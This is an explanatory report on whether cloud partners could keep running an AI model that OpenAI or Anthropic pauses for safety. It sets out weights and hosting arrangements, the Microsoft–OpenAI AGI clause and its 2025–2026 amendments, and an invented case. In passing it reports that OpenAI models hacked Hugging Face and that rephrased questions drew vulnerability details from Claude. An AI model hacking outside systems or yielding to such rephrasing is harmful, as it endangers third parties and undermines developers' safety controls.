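# Could a partner keep using an AI model its developer has paused? Licences, hosting and distribution rights at OpenAI and Anthropic

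## What a partner holds and what a pause would have to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that train the GPT and Claude AI models, sell them both directly and through larger companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computers and software. OpenAI sells through Microsoft and Amazon, and Anthropic sells through those two and Google. Sales through the three cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, a Hindustan Times report on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing.

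Here, "developer" means the company that trains a model, and "partner" means a company that licenses, hosts or sells it. A "pause" is a developer's decision, on safety grounds, to withdraw a model, withhold its release or stop training it. If OpenAI or Anthropic decided a model was too dangerous to offer, it could close its own service the same day. But a partner might still have a copy of the model on its machines, or a contract for it, and paying customers. Could the partner keep using the model?

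The question became practical in 2026 because both developers paused training. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed training a new base model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft, and that OpenAI stopped some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The question also became harder to answer because Amazon started selling OpenAI's newest models that April, so OpenAI now has to extend any pause to two cloud companies.

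### What there is to hold

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs, and everything the model can do depends on them. Weights can be copied like any other file, which leaves the original in place, and the owner may not notice. *How to configure cross-account model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud business reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, describes an everyday case of sharing weights within a company. One team trains a model and keeps the weights in its own storage. A second team runs models for users from a separate account, and it cannot deploy the model until it gets access to those files.

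Running a trained model on a request, called inference, requires software as well as weights. This inference code loads the weights onto chips, turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the model and turns the result back into text. Writing it takes substantial engineering if the model needs many chips at once. Someone who obtained only the weights would have to write this code, but a partner that already runs the developer's earlier models probably has most of what it needs.

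Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to one kind of work. It changes the weights or adds to them, so the result is a new variant. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Share a model for another account to use*, a variant that a customer makes on Bedrock is by default available only in the account and geographical region where the customer made it. A customer can therefore have a model with its own name on it that stops working when the service stops. A partner that holds the weights could make a variant that the developer has never tested, and a demand to delete the original might not cover that variant unless the contract said so.

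A company that hosts a model, meaning that it supplies the machines the model runs on, does not necessarily run the model itself. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, and for some models customers can choose between machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic's machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both options as an "Anthropic-operated service". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, also states that Anthropic operates the inference and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) found the same in Microsoft's documentation, which adds that automatic safeguards can flag a customer's material for review by Anthropic, in which case the material may leave Azure.

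Amazon sells Claude in two ways, which differ in who runs the models. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs them and Amazon handles login and billing. With Claude on Bedrock, AWS runs them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares the two and lists a different operator for each, although Anthropic now uses Amazon's infrastructure for Claude Platform on AWS as well.

Bedrock is the clearest example of a partner-operated service, in which the partner runs the model on its own systems instead of passing requests to the developer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team keeps a separate deployment account for each developer in each region. After the developer delivers a model to AWS, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in that account. The developer cannot access the account, so it cannot see customers' prompts or the model's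 answers.

This protects customers, as AWS says. Anthropic directs organisations in regulated industries to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company handling their data. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, will not allow Claude through Foundry because of how that service handles data. So some of the most careful customers are asking for the arrangement in which the developer has the least direct control over its own model. The same separation that prevents Anthropic from seeing a bank's prompts also prevents it from turning the model off, unless AWS has given it another way to do so.

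The remaining two items are permissions. An IP licence is permission to use a developer's intellectual property, such as weights, code or methods, within stated limits, for example only in certain products or until a certain year. A distribution right is permission to sell access to a model, and it doesn't necessarily include permission to copy the model, alter it or build on it. A reseller that forwards every request to the developer needs a distribution right but no copy of the model.

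Neither permission by itself gives a partner the model's weights. A company with a licence for a model it has never received can demand the model, and perhaps sue for it, but can't run it. A partner can also still have working weights on its servers after its right to use them has expired.

Owning shares in a developer is separate from having access to its models, although news reports often put a cloud company's investment and its model access in the same paragraph. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as primarily "strategic business partners". These shares give their holders an economic interest in Anthropic, but do not by themselves give them a copy of Claude.

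### Three cases

A withdrawn model is one that the developer released and then took out of service. A partner that has been running it has working weights, working code and staff who know both.

A withheld model is one that is finished, or nearly so, but that the developer has decided not to release. Depending on the timing, the developer may already have given a partner a copy for testing or to prepare for launch. Otherwise, the partner has only what it was promised in its contract.

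A halted model is one whose developer has stopped training it. This leaves checkpoints, which are partial versions saved during training, and the methods used to produce them. A checkpoint from late in training can be a capable model, and a company with enough chips could train it further. The methods may be worth more to a partner than any single checkpoint, because the partner could use them to start its own training run. Anthropic's 2026 delay barely fits this category. NDTV describes it as a delay to pre-training, the long first stage of training, and if that stage had not begun, there was no checkpoint to take.

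A partner has a copy of a model only if it can open and use the files in the ordinary course of its work. Developers rent much of their computing from their partners, and Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and chips to train and run Claude, according to Hindustan Times. Checkpoints of a halted model could therefore be on disks that Amazon owns, in an account that Anthropic controls. Owning those disks would not by itself give Amazon a copy.

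### Four tests

For any partner and any of the three cases, four questions decide whether the model could stay in use:

1. Does the partner have a copy?
2. May it use the copy?
3. Can it run the copy without the developer's help?
4. Would it choose to?

A partner cannot keep using a model if it has no copy or cannot run the files, whatever rights its contract gives it. A partner that has a working copy but no permission to use it can still physically run it, unless it decides to comply or a court stops it. A pause that rests on contract alone therefore depends on the partner's willingness to honour it and the developer's ability to enforce it in time.

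A partner needs more than inference code to run a model without the developer's help. The developer might keep control of part of the system, such as a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests for dangerous content. If the partner's service cannot answer a request until the classifier approves it, the developer can stop the service by turning the classifier off. But if the service can run without the classifier, turning it off would leave the dangerous model running with less protection than before. An abandoned model would also age, because nobody would repair new faults, but this would take months and would not shut the model down.

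A partner would have a financial reason to keep offering a paused model. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale of Claude, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's fees to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion on the year before. But the same companies also sell competing models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Hindustan Times reports, that they could favour their own, and it describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A partner with competing models might not object to a pause.

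Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, tested Claude Fable after its release, obtained information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took this to the White House. An export control followed. Amazon may have been sincerely worried, and some reports say it went to Anthropic first, but more cynical analysts pointed out that Amazon competes with Anthropic. The account is second-hand and Amazon's motive is unknown, but it is enough to rule out the assumption that a partner always wants the developer's model to be more widely available.

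### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Alder has been selling a model, Alder-3, for six months. Finch, an insurer, has software that sends each claim over the internet to Alder's servers and gets a summary back. Harbour, a cloud company, runs the model on its own servers, using weights and inference code that Alder delivered before the launch. It sells access to several thousand customers and pays Alder a share of each bill. Alder's safety team then discovers that a certain way of phrasing a request gets Alder-3 to write working attacks on hospital software. Alder has no quick fix, so it withdraws the model.

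Finch has no copy of Alder-3, so it can't keep using the model during a pause, and the other three tests hardly matter. Its contract might entitle it to service until December, in which case it may be owed some money, but the next claim it sends will return an error message. Finch still has six months of summaries and could try to train a small model on them, a technique known as distillation. That might produce a decent summariser of insurance claims, but it would not recreate Alder-3.

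Nothing changes at Harbour on Tuesday. It still has its copy of the model, which its engineers have been running for half a year without Alder's involvement. Unless Alder kept some necessary part on its own servers, Harbour's continued use of the model now depends on whether it has permission and whether it chooses to continue.

Whether Harbour may keep using Alder-3 depends on the wording of its contract with Alder. If Alder must give thirty days' notice to withdraw a model, Harbour may lawfully keep selling Alder-3 for those thirty days, even though Alder has found it dangerous. If the contract requires Harbour to stop as soon as it receives a safety notice, its permission ends when the notice arrives, but someone at Harbour still has to turn the model off. If Harbour has a licence for a fixed number of years with no exception for safety, Alder can only ask it to stop.

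Harbour then has to decide whether to stop. Stopping would lose it fees and infuriate customers who built products on Alder-3. But it now has a written warning about hospital software, which would look very bad in a lawsuit if it kept going and an attack followed. It also wants Alder's next model, and Alder may be in no hurry to deliver one to a partner that ignored its last warning, though a licence that covers future models would weaken that threat. Most companies would probably stop, but a safety measure needs more certainty than that, and a partner might take two weeks to stop when the developer wanted it done in two hours.

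Suppose Alder then finishes a stronger model, Alder-4, and decides to withhold it. Harbour's position depends on whether Alder has already delivered the files. Harbour needs them before launch day if it wants to start selling that morning. If Alder changes its mind after delivery, Harbour has a working copy of an unreleased model, but a distribution right that covers only released models would not let Harbour sell it. If Alder changes its mind before delivery, Harbour has at most a claim under its contract. Alder can refuse to deliver anything and contest the claim later, which is a much stronger position than having to ask for the files back.

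Alder halts Alder-5 midway through training, so Harbour would normally have no checkpoint of it. The danger in this case is that a company with plenty of its own chips and researchers could hold a licence broad enough to cover Alder's training methods. In all three cases, Finch gets only what Alder's servers send it.

### The real partners

Five relationships matter. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI includes an IP licence, and OpenAI (2026) outlined its current terms in April when announcing the companies' amended agreement. The Hindustan Times reported the stakes in Anthropic and Anthropic's own spending commitments, which it must pay whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

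| Partner | Developer | How the partner offers the models | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Sells them in Foundry; holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Major shareholder and OpenAI's primary cloud partner |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Runs Claude on Bedrock; also bills for a service that Anthropic runs | Stake of roughly 9%; Anthropic must spend $110 billion with it through 2036 |
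| Google | Anthropic | Sells Claude through its cloud platform, Vertex AI | Stake of at least 6.6%; Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with it through 2033 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Sells Claude in Foundry; Anthropic runs it | Anthropic must spend $44.9 billion with it |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Sells OpenAI's newest models on Bedrock, since April 2026 | Purchases count toward customers' existing spending commitments to AWS |

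Amazon's sale of OpenAI models is the newest of these arrangements and has grown quickly. It began on 28 April 2026 as a limited preview, which OpenAI (2026) presented as an expansion of an existing partnership. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) told customers that they could use the models through the Bedrock services they already used, including fine-tuning. By July, three models of the GPT-5.6 family were on general sale there, and Amazon (2026) specified that they run on Bedrock's own inference engine. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, reached Microsoft's customers first, through a limited-access programme in Foundry that Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September. Five days later it was on general sale at Amazon, again on the Bedrock engine, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally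 available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). This suggests that AWS operates the OpenAI models itself, as it does Claude on Bedrock.

Microsoft appears in the table twice, in very different positions. Anthropic could withdraw a Claude model from Foundry by switching off a service it runs itself, whereas OpenAI would be withdrawing a GPT model from a company that has a licence to OpenAI's models for another six years.

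## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract from 2019 to 2025 and its AGI clause

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models used to depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most human work at least as well as people can. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose some or all of its rights. This unusual condition, the AGI clause, was the best-known way for OpenAI to take its technology away from Microsoft because of what the technology could do. Of the contract's terms, it seems the most likely to have supported a pause.

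The evidence about the contract is uneven. It consists of one quoted line of the contract, the companies' announcements, papers from a lawsuit, and reporters' accounts of documents and conversations. The announcements are reliable about what they include, but they are short, and contract summaries usually leave out the conditions that lawyers would dispute.

### The 2019 agreement

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. In return it got exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire, whose reporter reviewed more than 200 court documents. The documents came from the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant. GeekWire cautions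 that the record is partial because Musk's side selected the documents to support his claims. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had filed too late. The verdict therefore did not depend on what the companies' contracts meant.

The 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit at the trial. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a short item from The Verge, reports that the agreement is 36 pages long and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The item quotes nothing else from the agreement, so the information below about the other 2019 terms comes from announcements, court papers and the press.

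The definition is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the charter's definition alongside later versions. It works well enough in a charter, but it is an odd basis for a billion-dollar licence. It doesn't specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, or whether a system would qualify if it beat people at every desk job but could not repair a boiler. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model meets the definition, and so could two companies with money at stake.

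According to press reports, OpenAI had the power to answer these questions. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. The Information reports that the decision belonged to OpenAI's board. It says Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030, and the only risk to that access was that the board would decide the AI could outsmart humans and move to cut Microsoft off. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. That may explain why such a large contract included such a vague definition.

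OpenAI wrote in its July 2019 announcement that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, put it more strongly, telling Fortune (2019) that "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

Brockman's remark matters more for a pause than the definition of AGI does. If it was accurate, OpenAI had a much simpler option in 2019 than invoking the AGI clause: it could finish a model, decide that it was dangerous and decline to license it. The IPKat (2026), a blog on intellectual property law, describes a 2020 agreement that is consistent with this, which gave Microsoft exclusive access to one model, GPT-3. A separate agreement would have been unnecessary if the 2019 contract had already given Microsoft access to every model, although the companies may have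 needed it only to make the access exclusive.

But Brockman was reassuring the public about a new deal with a very large company, and the companies signed further agreements later. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court papers, lists Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Each came with a "Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement", which gave Microsoft exclusive cloud rights and the rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and build its supercomputers. The digest describes these permissions but mentions neither a duty to deliver each new model by a certain date nor a right for OpenAI to refuse delivery on safety grounds. By October 2025 the companies described Microsoft's rights as covering OpenAI's models and products in general, and did not suggest that OpenAI could choose which ones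 to license.

Microsoft also had some power over OpenAI as a company. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that gave Microsoft approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to its investors, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the investors by amount contributed, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the money, so it had an effective veto. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include releasing a model or holding one back, so on this evidence Microsoft could not order OpenAI to launch anything.

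### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to Willison's account of the report, the 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI provided that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit condition as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also be able to earn the money.

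OpenAI limited how much profit each investor could take. Ithildin lists Microsoft's limits from the court papers as $20 billion on its first investment, $12 billion on the second and $60 billion on the third, a total of $92 billion. If The Information's documents refer to the same limits, most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's share. The AGI clause would then have taken effect only when OpenAI could pay Microsoft nearly everything it had promised.

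The profit test is a sensible protection for an investor, but it has very little to do with how dangerous a model is. A model that helped people design a pathogen might never earn anything, while a harmless model that wrote advertisements extremely well might pass the test.

The condition was also less precise than it looks, even with a dollar figure, because the systems had to have the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's board could have argued that a new system was capable of earning $100 billion long before it had earned any of it, and Microsoft could have replied that a forecast did not prove the system had that ability.

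The reports also conflict on what would happen after AGI. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That is hard to reconcile with The Information's other report that the board could cut Microsoft off. The companies' October 2025 announcement supports the second account, because it presented Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI as new, which would make little sense if Microsoft had already held them.

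In 2025 the argument over the clause extended to an unpublished OpenAI paper that sorted progress towards AGI into levels. If OpenAI had published a five-level scale and put its current models on level two, for example, Microsoft could have cited the scale to dispute any declaration of AGI in the next year or so. A scale that rated the models higher might have helped OpenAI justify an early declaration. The clause therefore gave OpenAI a commercial reason to be careful about what it wrote on its models' capabilities, which is a bad incentive for a company whose warnings the public may need to rely on.

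OpenAI also wanted Microsoft's approval that year to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. GeekWire reports that Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. The two companies signed a memorandum in September 2025 and gave themselves 45 days to finish the agreement. They therefore settled the future of the AGI clause as part of a wider deal about ownership and money.

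### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement on 28 October 2025 in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft supported the restructuring and afterwards held roughly 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth about $135 billion. The announcement is a list of short points, not the contract itself, but it is in the companies' own words and so is better evidence than a leak.

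| What Microsoft had | What it covered | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | After 2032 |
| Research IP | Confidential methods for developing models, including models meant only for internal deployment or research | When an expert panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
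| Non-research IP | Model architecture, weights, inference code, fine-tuning code, and data-centre hardware and software | No separate date |
| Exclusivity | Exclusive IP rights, and Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models | At AGI |
| Revenue share | Payments from OpenAI to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer time |

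OpenAI still had to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts now had to verify the declaration, so OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. The companies announced no veto for Microsoft. It was unclear how the panel would work. The Decoder complained that the companies had published no clear definition of AGI, no criteria and no names, and that the two parties with the most money at stake were still making the decision.

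Timing would also have been a problem. Microsoft's research rights would have continued until the expert panel verified AGI, even if OpenAI had declared it earlier because it feared its own model. The announcement sets no deadline for the panel's decision.

A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would also have changed much less than before. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any model that counted as AGI, but lost its exclusivity, its research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. These consequences are mostly commercial, and several would have made OpenAI richer, since it could have stopped accruing payments to Microsoft and sold its API through other clouds. Microsoft would therefore have had good reason to suspect that any declaration of AGI, however sincere, was motivated by money.

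The words "with appropriate safety guardrails" are the only reference to safety among the listed terms. They could mean that Microsoft had to add safeguards before using a model, that OpenAI could add them before handing it over, or that the companies had to agree on them. The announcement doesn't specify who would judge what was appropriate or what would happen if the companies disagreed.

OpenAI's best argument from these words would be that no available safeguard is good enough for some models, so the condition is not met and Microsoft has no right to them. That argument is reasonable, but Microsoft could answer that the parties had already agreed it could use such models and that these words only concern *how* it would use them. The phrase is also attached to models developed after AGI. It does not mention dangerous models from before AGI, which are the kind a developer would be most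 likely to pause in the next year or two.

### Models that OpenAI never meant to release

AI companies use some of their models only in-house, for instance to write code, test research ideas or produce training material for other models. A model that a developer withholds on safety grounds could easily end up being used this way. If Microsoft's rights had covered only the models OpenAI sold, OpenAI could have kept a model from Microsoft simply by not releasing it. The October 2025 terms prevented this, at least until 2030 or the panel's verdict, because Microsoft's rights extended to research IP, which included models "intended for internal deployment or research only".

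It is hard to tell what those rights covered. The announcement counts internal-only models as research IP, then adds that "beyond that" research IP does not include model weights, even though a model consists mostly of its weights. Suppose OpenAI had trained a model purely to help its own researchers. On one reading, the whole model, including its weights, was research IP, and Microsoft's rights to it would have ended early if the panel had verified AGI. On another, only the confidential knowledge about the model was research IP. The weights would then have been non-research IP, which Microsoft "retains", and verification of AGI would not have affected Microsoft's rights to them.

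Lockwood, summarising the deal on a personal website, had the same difficulty and asked whether Microsoft kept both kinds of rights on different terms. The IPKat assumes that Microsoft held both. That seems right, since research IP would not need its own end date if Microsoft had no rights to it. It is still unclear which kind applied to the weights of an internal model, but on either reading Microsoft had a claim to something while the model was new.

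Under the announcement's wording, a model's status depends on what OpenAI intended for it, so it is unclear how to treat a model that OpenAI trained for release and then withheld. If the original intention counts, the model was never research IP, and Microsoft's ordinary rights to models would presumably have applied through 2032. If the later decision to withhold it counts, it became an internal model, and Microsoft's rights might have ended sooner. OpenAI would have preferred the second interpretation, but it would still have been bound by the licence under either.

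The announcement's definition of research IP covered the confidential methods used to develop models, with no exception for methods from a training run that OpenAI had stopped.

The announcement also doesn't say what Microsoft could do with research IP, and none of the published terms rules out commercial use. Microsoft may have been allowed to study OpenAI's methods and apply them in its own work, but not to sell an unreleased OpenAI model. The label "research" suggests this limit without imposing it, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to have agreed to let Microsoft launch a model that OpenAI had decided to hold back.

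OpenAI's summary also included no duty to deliver an internal model, so Microsoft might have had rights to a model whose files it had never received. In February 2026, the companies issued a joint statement to assure people that OpenAI's new funding and partners had changed nothing between them. They said Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and "access" to intellectual property across OpenAI's models. "Access" is a slightly stronger word because it suggests that Microsoft could actually get the material, but a press statement written to calm investors is weak evidence of what was on Microsoft's servers.

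### Whether the clause was a safety brake

The case for treating the AGI clause as a safety brake starts with OpenAI's origins. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an October 2015 email in which Altman proposed a small safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. These proposals predate OpenAI, but they show that its founders wanted a body that could block a technology's release.

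The clause extended a similar idea to Microsoft. OpenAI's board answered to a nonprofit mission and had no duty to make Microsoft money. If the board judged that OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would become, in Willison's phrase, "null and void". On this account, OpenAI would not have had to prove in advance that the system was harmful, or persuade Microsoft that it was. The clause would have applied to the most powerful systems, where a profit-seeking licensee might do the most damage. Even if never invoked, it could have given Microsoft a reason to listen to OpenAI, because Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights. The effort that went into rewriting the clause in 2025 suggests that both companies thought this power mattered.

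The clause applied only to AGI, a system that could outperform people at most valuable work, but a model can be dangerous long before it reaches that level. Altman's safety board would have had a say over anything that could be dangerous. The hypothetical model Alder-3, for example, could write working attacks on hospital software but might be bad at accounting or law. To keep such a model from Microsoft under the clause, OpenAI would have had to announce that it had achieved AGI, which everyone would have known was false.

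Declaring AGI is also far too big a step for most pauses. A developer may want to hold a model back for three weeks while it fixes a fault, but it can't declare AGI for three weeks and then withdraw the declaration. Invoking the clause would have permanently ended a large part of a commercial relationship, and companies do not do that lightly, even when their safety staff are worried.

Microsoft would then have contested the declaration. The Daily Star column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the secrecy of the agreement and the sums involved made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. Each side could have found support in the definition of AGI. The 2019 text required a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable *work*, whereas OpenAI's public definition in 2025, as reported by Fortune, required it only to match them at most economically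 valuable *cognitive tasks*, which is considerably easier. If the $100 billion condition also applied, Microsoft could have accepted that a system was highly capable and still denied that it was AGI. Such a dispute could take months, and Microsoft would have had an argument for continuing to use the system in the meantime.

In November 2023 the board also turned out to have less power in practice than on paper. The details here come from GeekWire's account of the court documents. The board fired Altman on a Friday, and Microsoft learned of it only 10 to 15 minutes before he did. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues. It estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion. By Tuesday night Altman was back as chief executive, with a new board. Microsoft's executives had discussed candidates for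 that board with him by text message and had rejected at least one outright.

The board's dispute with Altman was about his candour with directors, not the AGI clause. But according to The Information, the same board could have cut off Microsoft's access. It had full legal authority to fire Altman, yet its decision lasted less than five days. Ending Microsoft's licence would have given Microsoft an even stronger reason to react. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could put pressure on the board by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

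It is also unclear whether the clause covered models that Microsoft already had. OpenAI's 2019 announcement referred to licensing "pre-AGI technologies". On a natural reading, a model licensed before AGI remained a pre-AGI technology afterwards, so Microsoft could have kept selling it. Willison's summary is broader and says Microsoft would have lost all commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The public record does not settle which is correct. This uncertainty is serious for a withdrawn model, which by definition has already been on sale. Even on the broader reading, the clause would have ended Microsoft's permission without removing any copies of the weights.

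The October 2025 terms removed most of the AGI clause's remaining use as a safety measure. OpenAI could no longer decide alone that it had reached AGI, and the panel's agreement would not have ended Microsoft's rights to any model before 2033. If the panel had verified AGI before the end of 2030, Microsoft would still have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential methods and, on one reading, to the models that OpenAI kept for itself. OpenAI might have welcomed that if it was worried about safety, but the amended agreement that Microsoft announced in April 2026 removed the clause.

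## The April 2026 licence and a model OpenAI withholds

The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026 gives Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" through 2032. If OpenAI withheld a dangerous model, Microsoft's claim to it would probably depend on that phrase. Both companies published the terms as the same five short points, which do not mention safety, unreleased models or any duty to deliver a model.

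| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, until AGI | All products, on any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its revenue from OpenAI's models | None |
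| Research IP | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

Now that Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can give other companies the same rights, so a future pause may have to apply to more companies. Losing exclusivity does not reduce what Microsoft itself may do with a model.

OpenAI's products must also ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling to support them, which is an odd requirement. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases it as "unable or unwilling", which is probably what the companies meant. The difference would matter if Microsoft refused to carry a model it considered unsafe. OpenAI could launch the model on another cloud under Foley's reading,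 but under the literal one Microsoft could delay the launch everywhere by refusing a model it was technically able to support.

One press report conflicts with the companies' account of when the licence ends. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times article carried by the Irish Times, states without giving a source that Microsoft will retain a non-exclusive licence *after* 2032. The companies wrote that the licence would "now" be non-exclusive, meaning from April 2026, so the reporter most likely attached the change to the wrong date. The contract might let Microsoft keep using models it received before the end of 2032, but neither company has announced such a term. On the public evidence, Microsoft's permission expires at the end of 2032.

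A July report of a newer agreement almost certainly describes the April terms. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, wrote on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership again, but every contract term in his report matches April's. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), filed the next day, lists extensions of the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026 and none later. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), an article on the quarterly report Microsoft filed on 28 October, still treats the April agreement as current.

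### Why the companies reopened the contract

The immediate cause of the April revision was OpenAI's deal with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud business was to become the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business customers, according to Marketing Edge. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. Microsoft and OpenAI had already loosened other exclusive terms, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that the API terms had stayed the same until April.

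Microsoft worried that the Amazon deal would breach its contract, and the Financial Times reported that the company was considering legal action. Citing The Information, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then personally negotiated the changes over several weeks.

Accounts of what each side got differ slightly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a simple trade in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and in return no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its sales. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The person also mentioned royalty-free access to a frontier model, guaranteed revenue and no longer having to fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause.

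None of these accounts mentions a disagreement about a dangerous model. The companies were settling a dispute about where OpenAI could sell its products, which may explain why the announced terms give so little guidance on safety.

The dispute still gives some idea of how the companies might handle a pause. Microsoft was apparently willing to consider suing its most important AI partner, but it made a deal instead, about two months after Amazon's investment. That is quick for a contract of this size, but it would be a very long time for a partner to keep running a model that could help people attack hospitals.

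### What the end of the AGI clause changed

Under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, reaching AGI could no longer end Microsoft's permission to use a model. The Irish Times describes the clause the companies removed in April 2026 as one that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. That description fits the early contract, but the October terms had made it out of date.

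Removing the AGI clause took away an event that could have ended some of Microsoft's rights, but not its basic licence to OpenAI's models. Of those rights, exclusivity is now gone anyway, and the companies made the revenue share "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Only the research rights matter much for a pause, and they were due to end after 2030 even without AGI.

The April announcement also leaves out the October condition that Microsoft's use of post-AGI models would come "with appropriate safety guardrails". Terms that an amendment does not change normally stay in force, so the condition may still be in the contract. But if the contract no longer provides any way to establish that OpenAI has reached AGI, it is unclear when the condition would start to apply. The companies could have fixed this by extending the condition to every model, or they could have deleted it, but they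 have not announced either change.

### The wind-down of research transfers

OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had established a "wind-down process" to stop transferring frontier research IP to Microsoft, "other than what is necessary for Microsoft to commercialise". This change does not appear in the joint announcement. Research IP included models meant only for in-house use, so the wind-down could keep some of OpenAI's most sensitive unreleased work from Microsoft.

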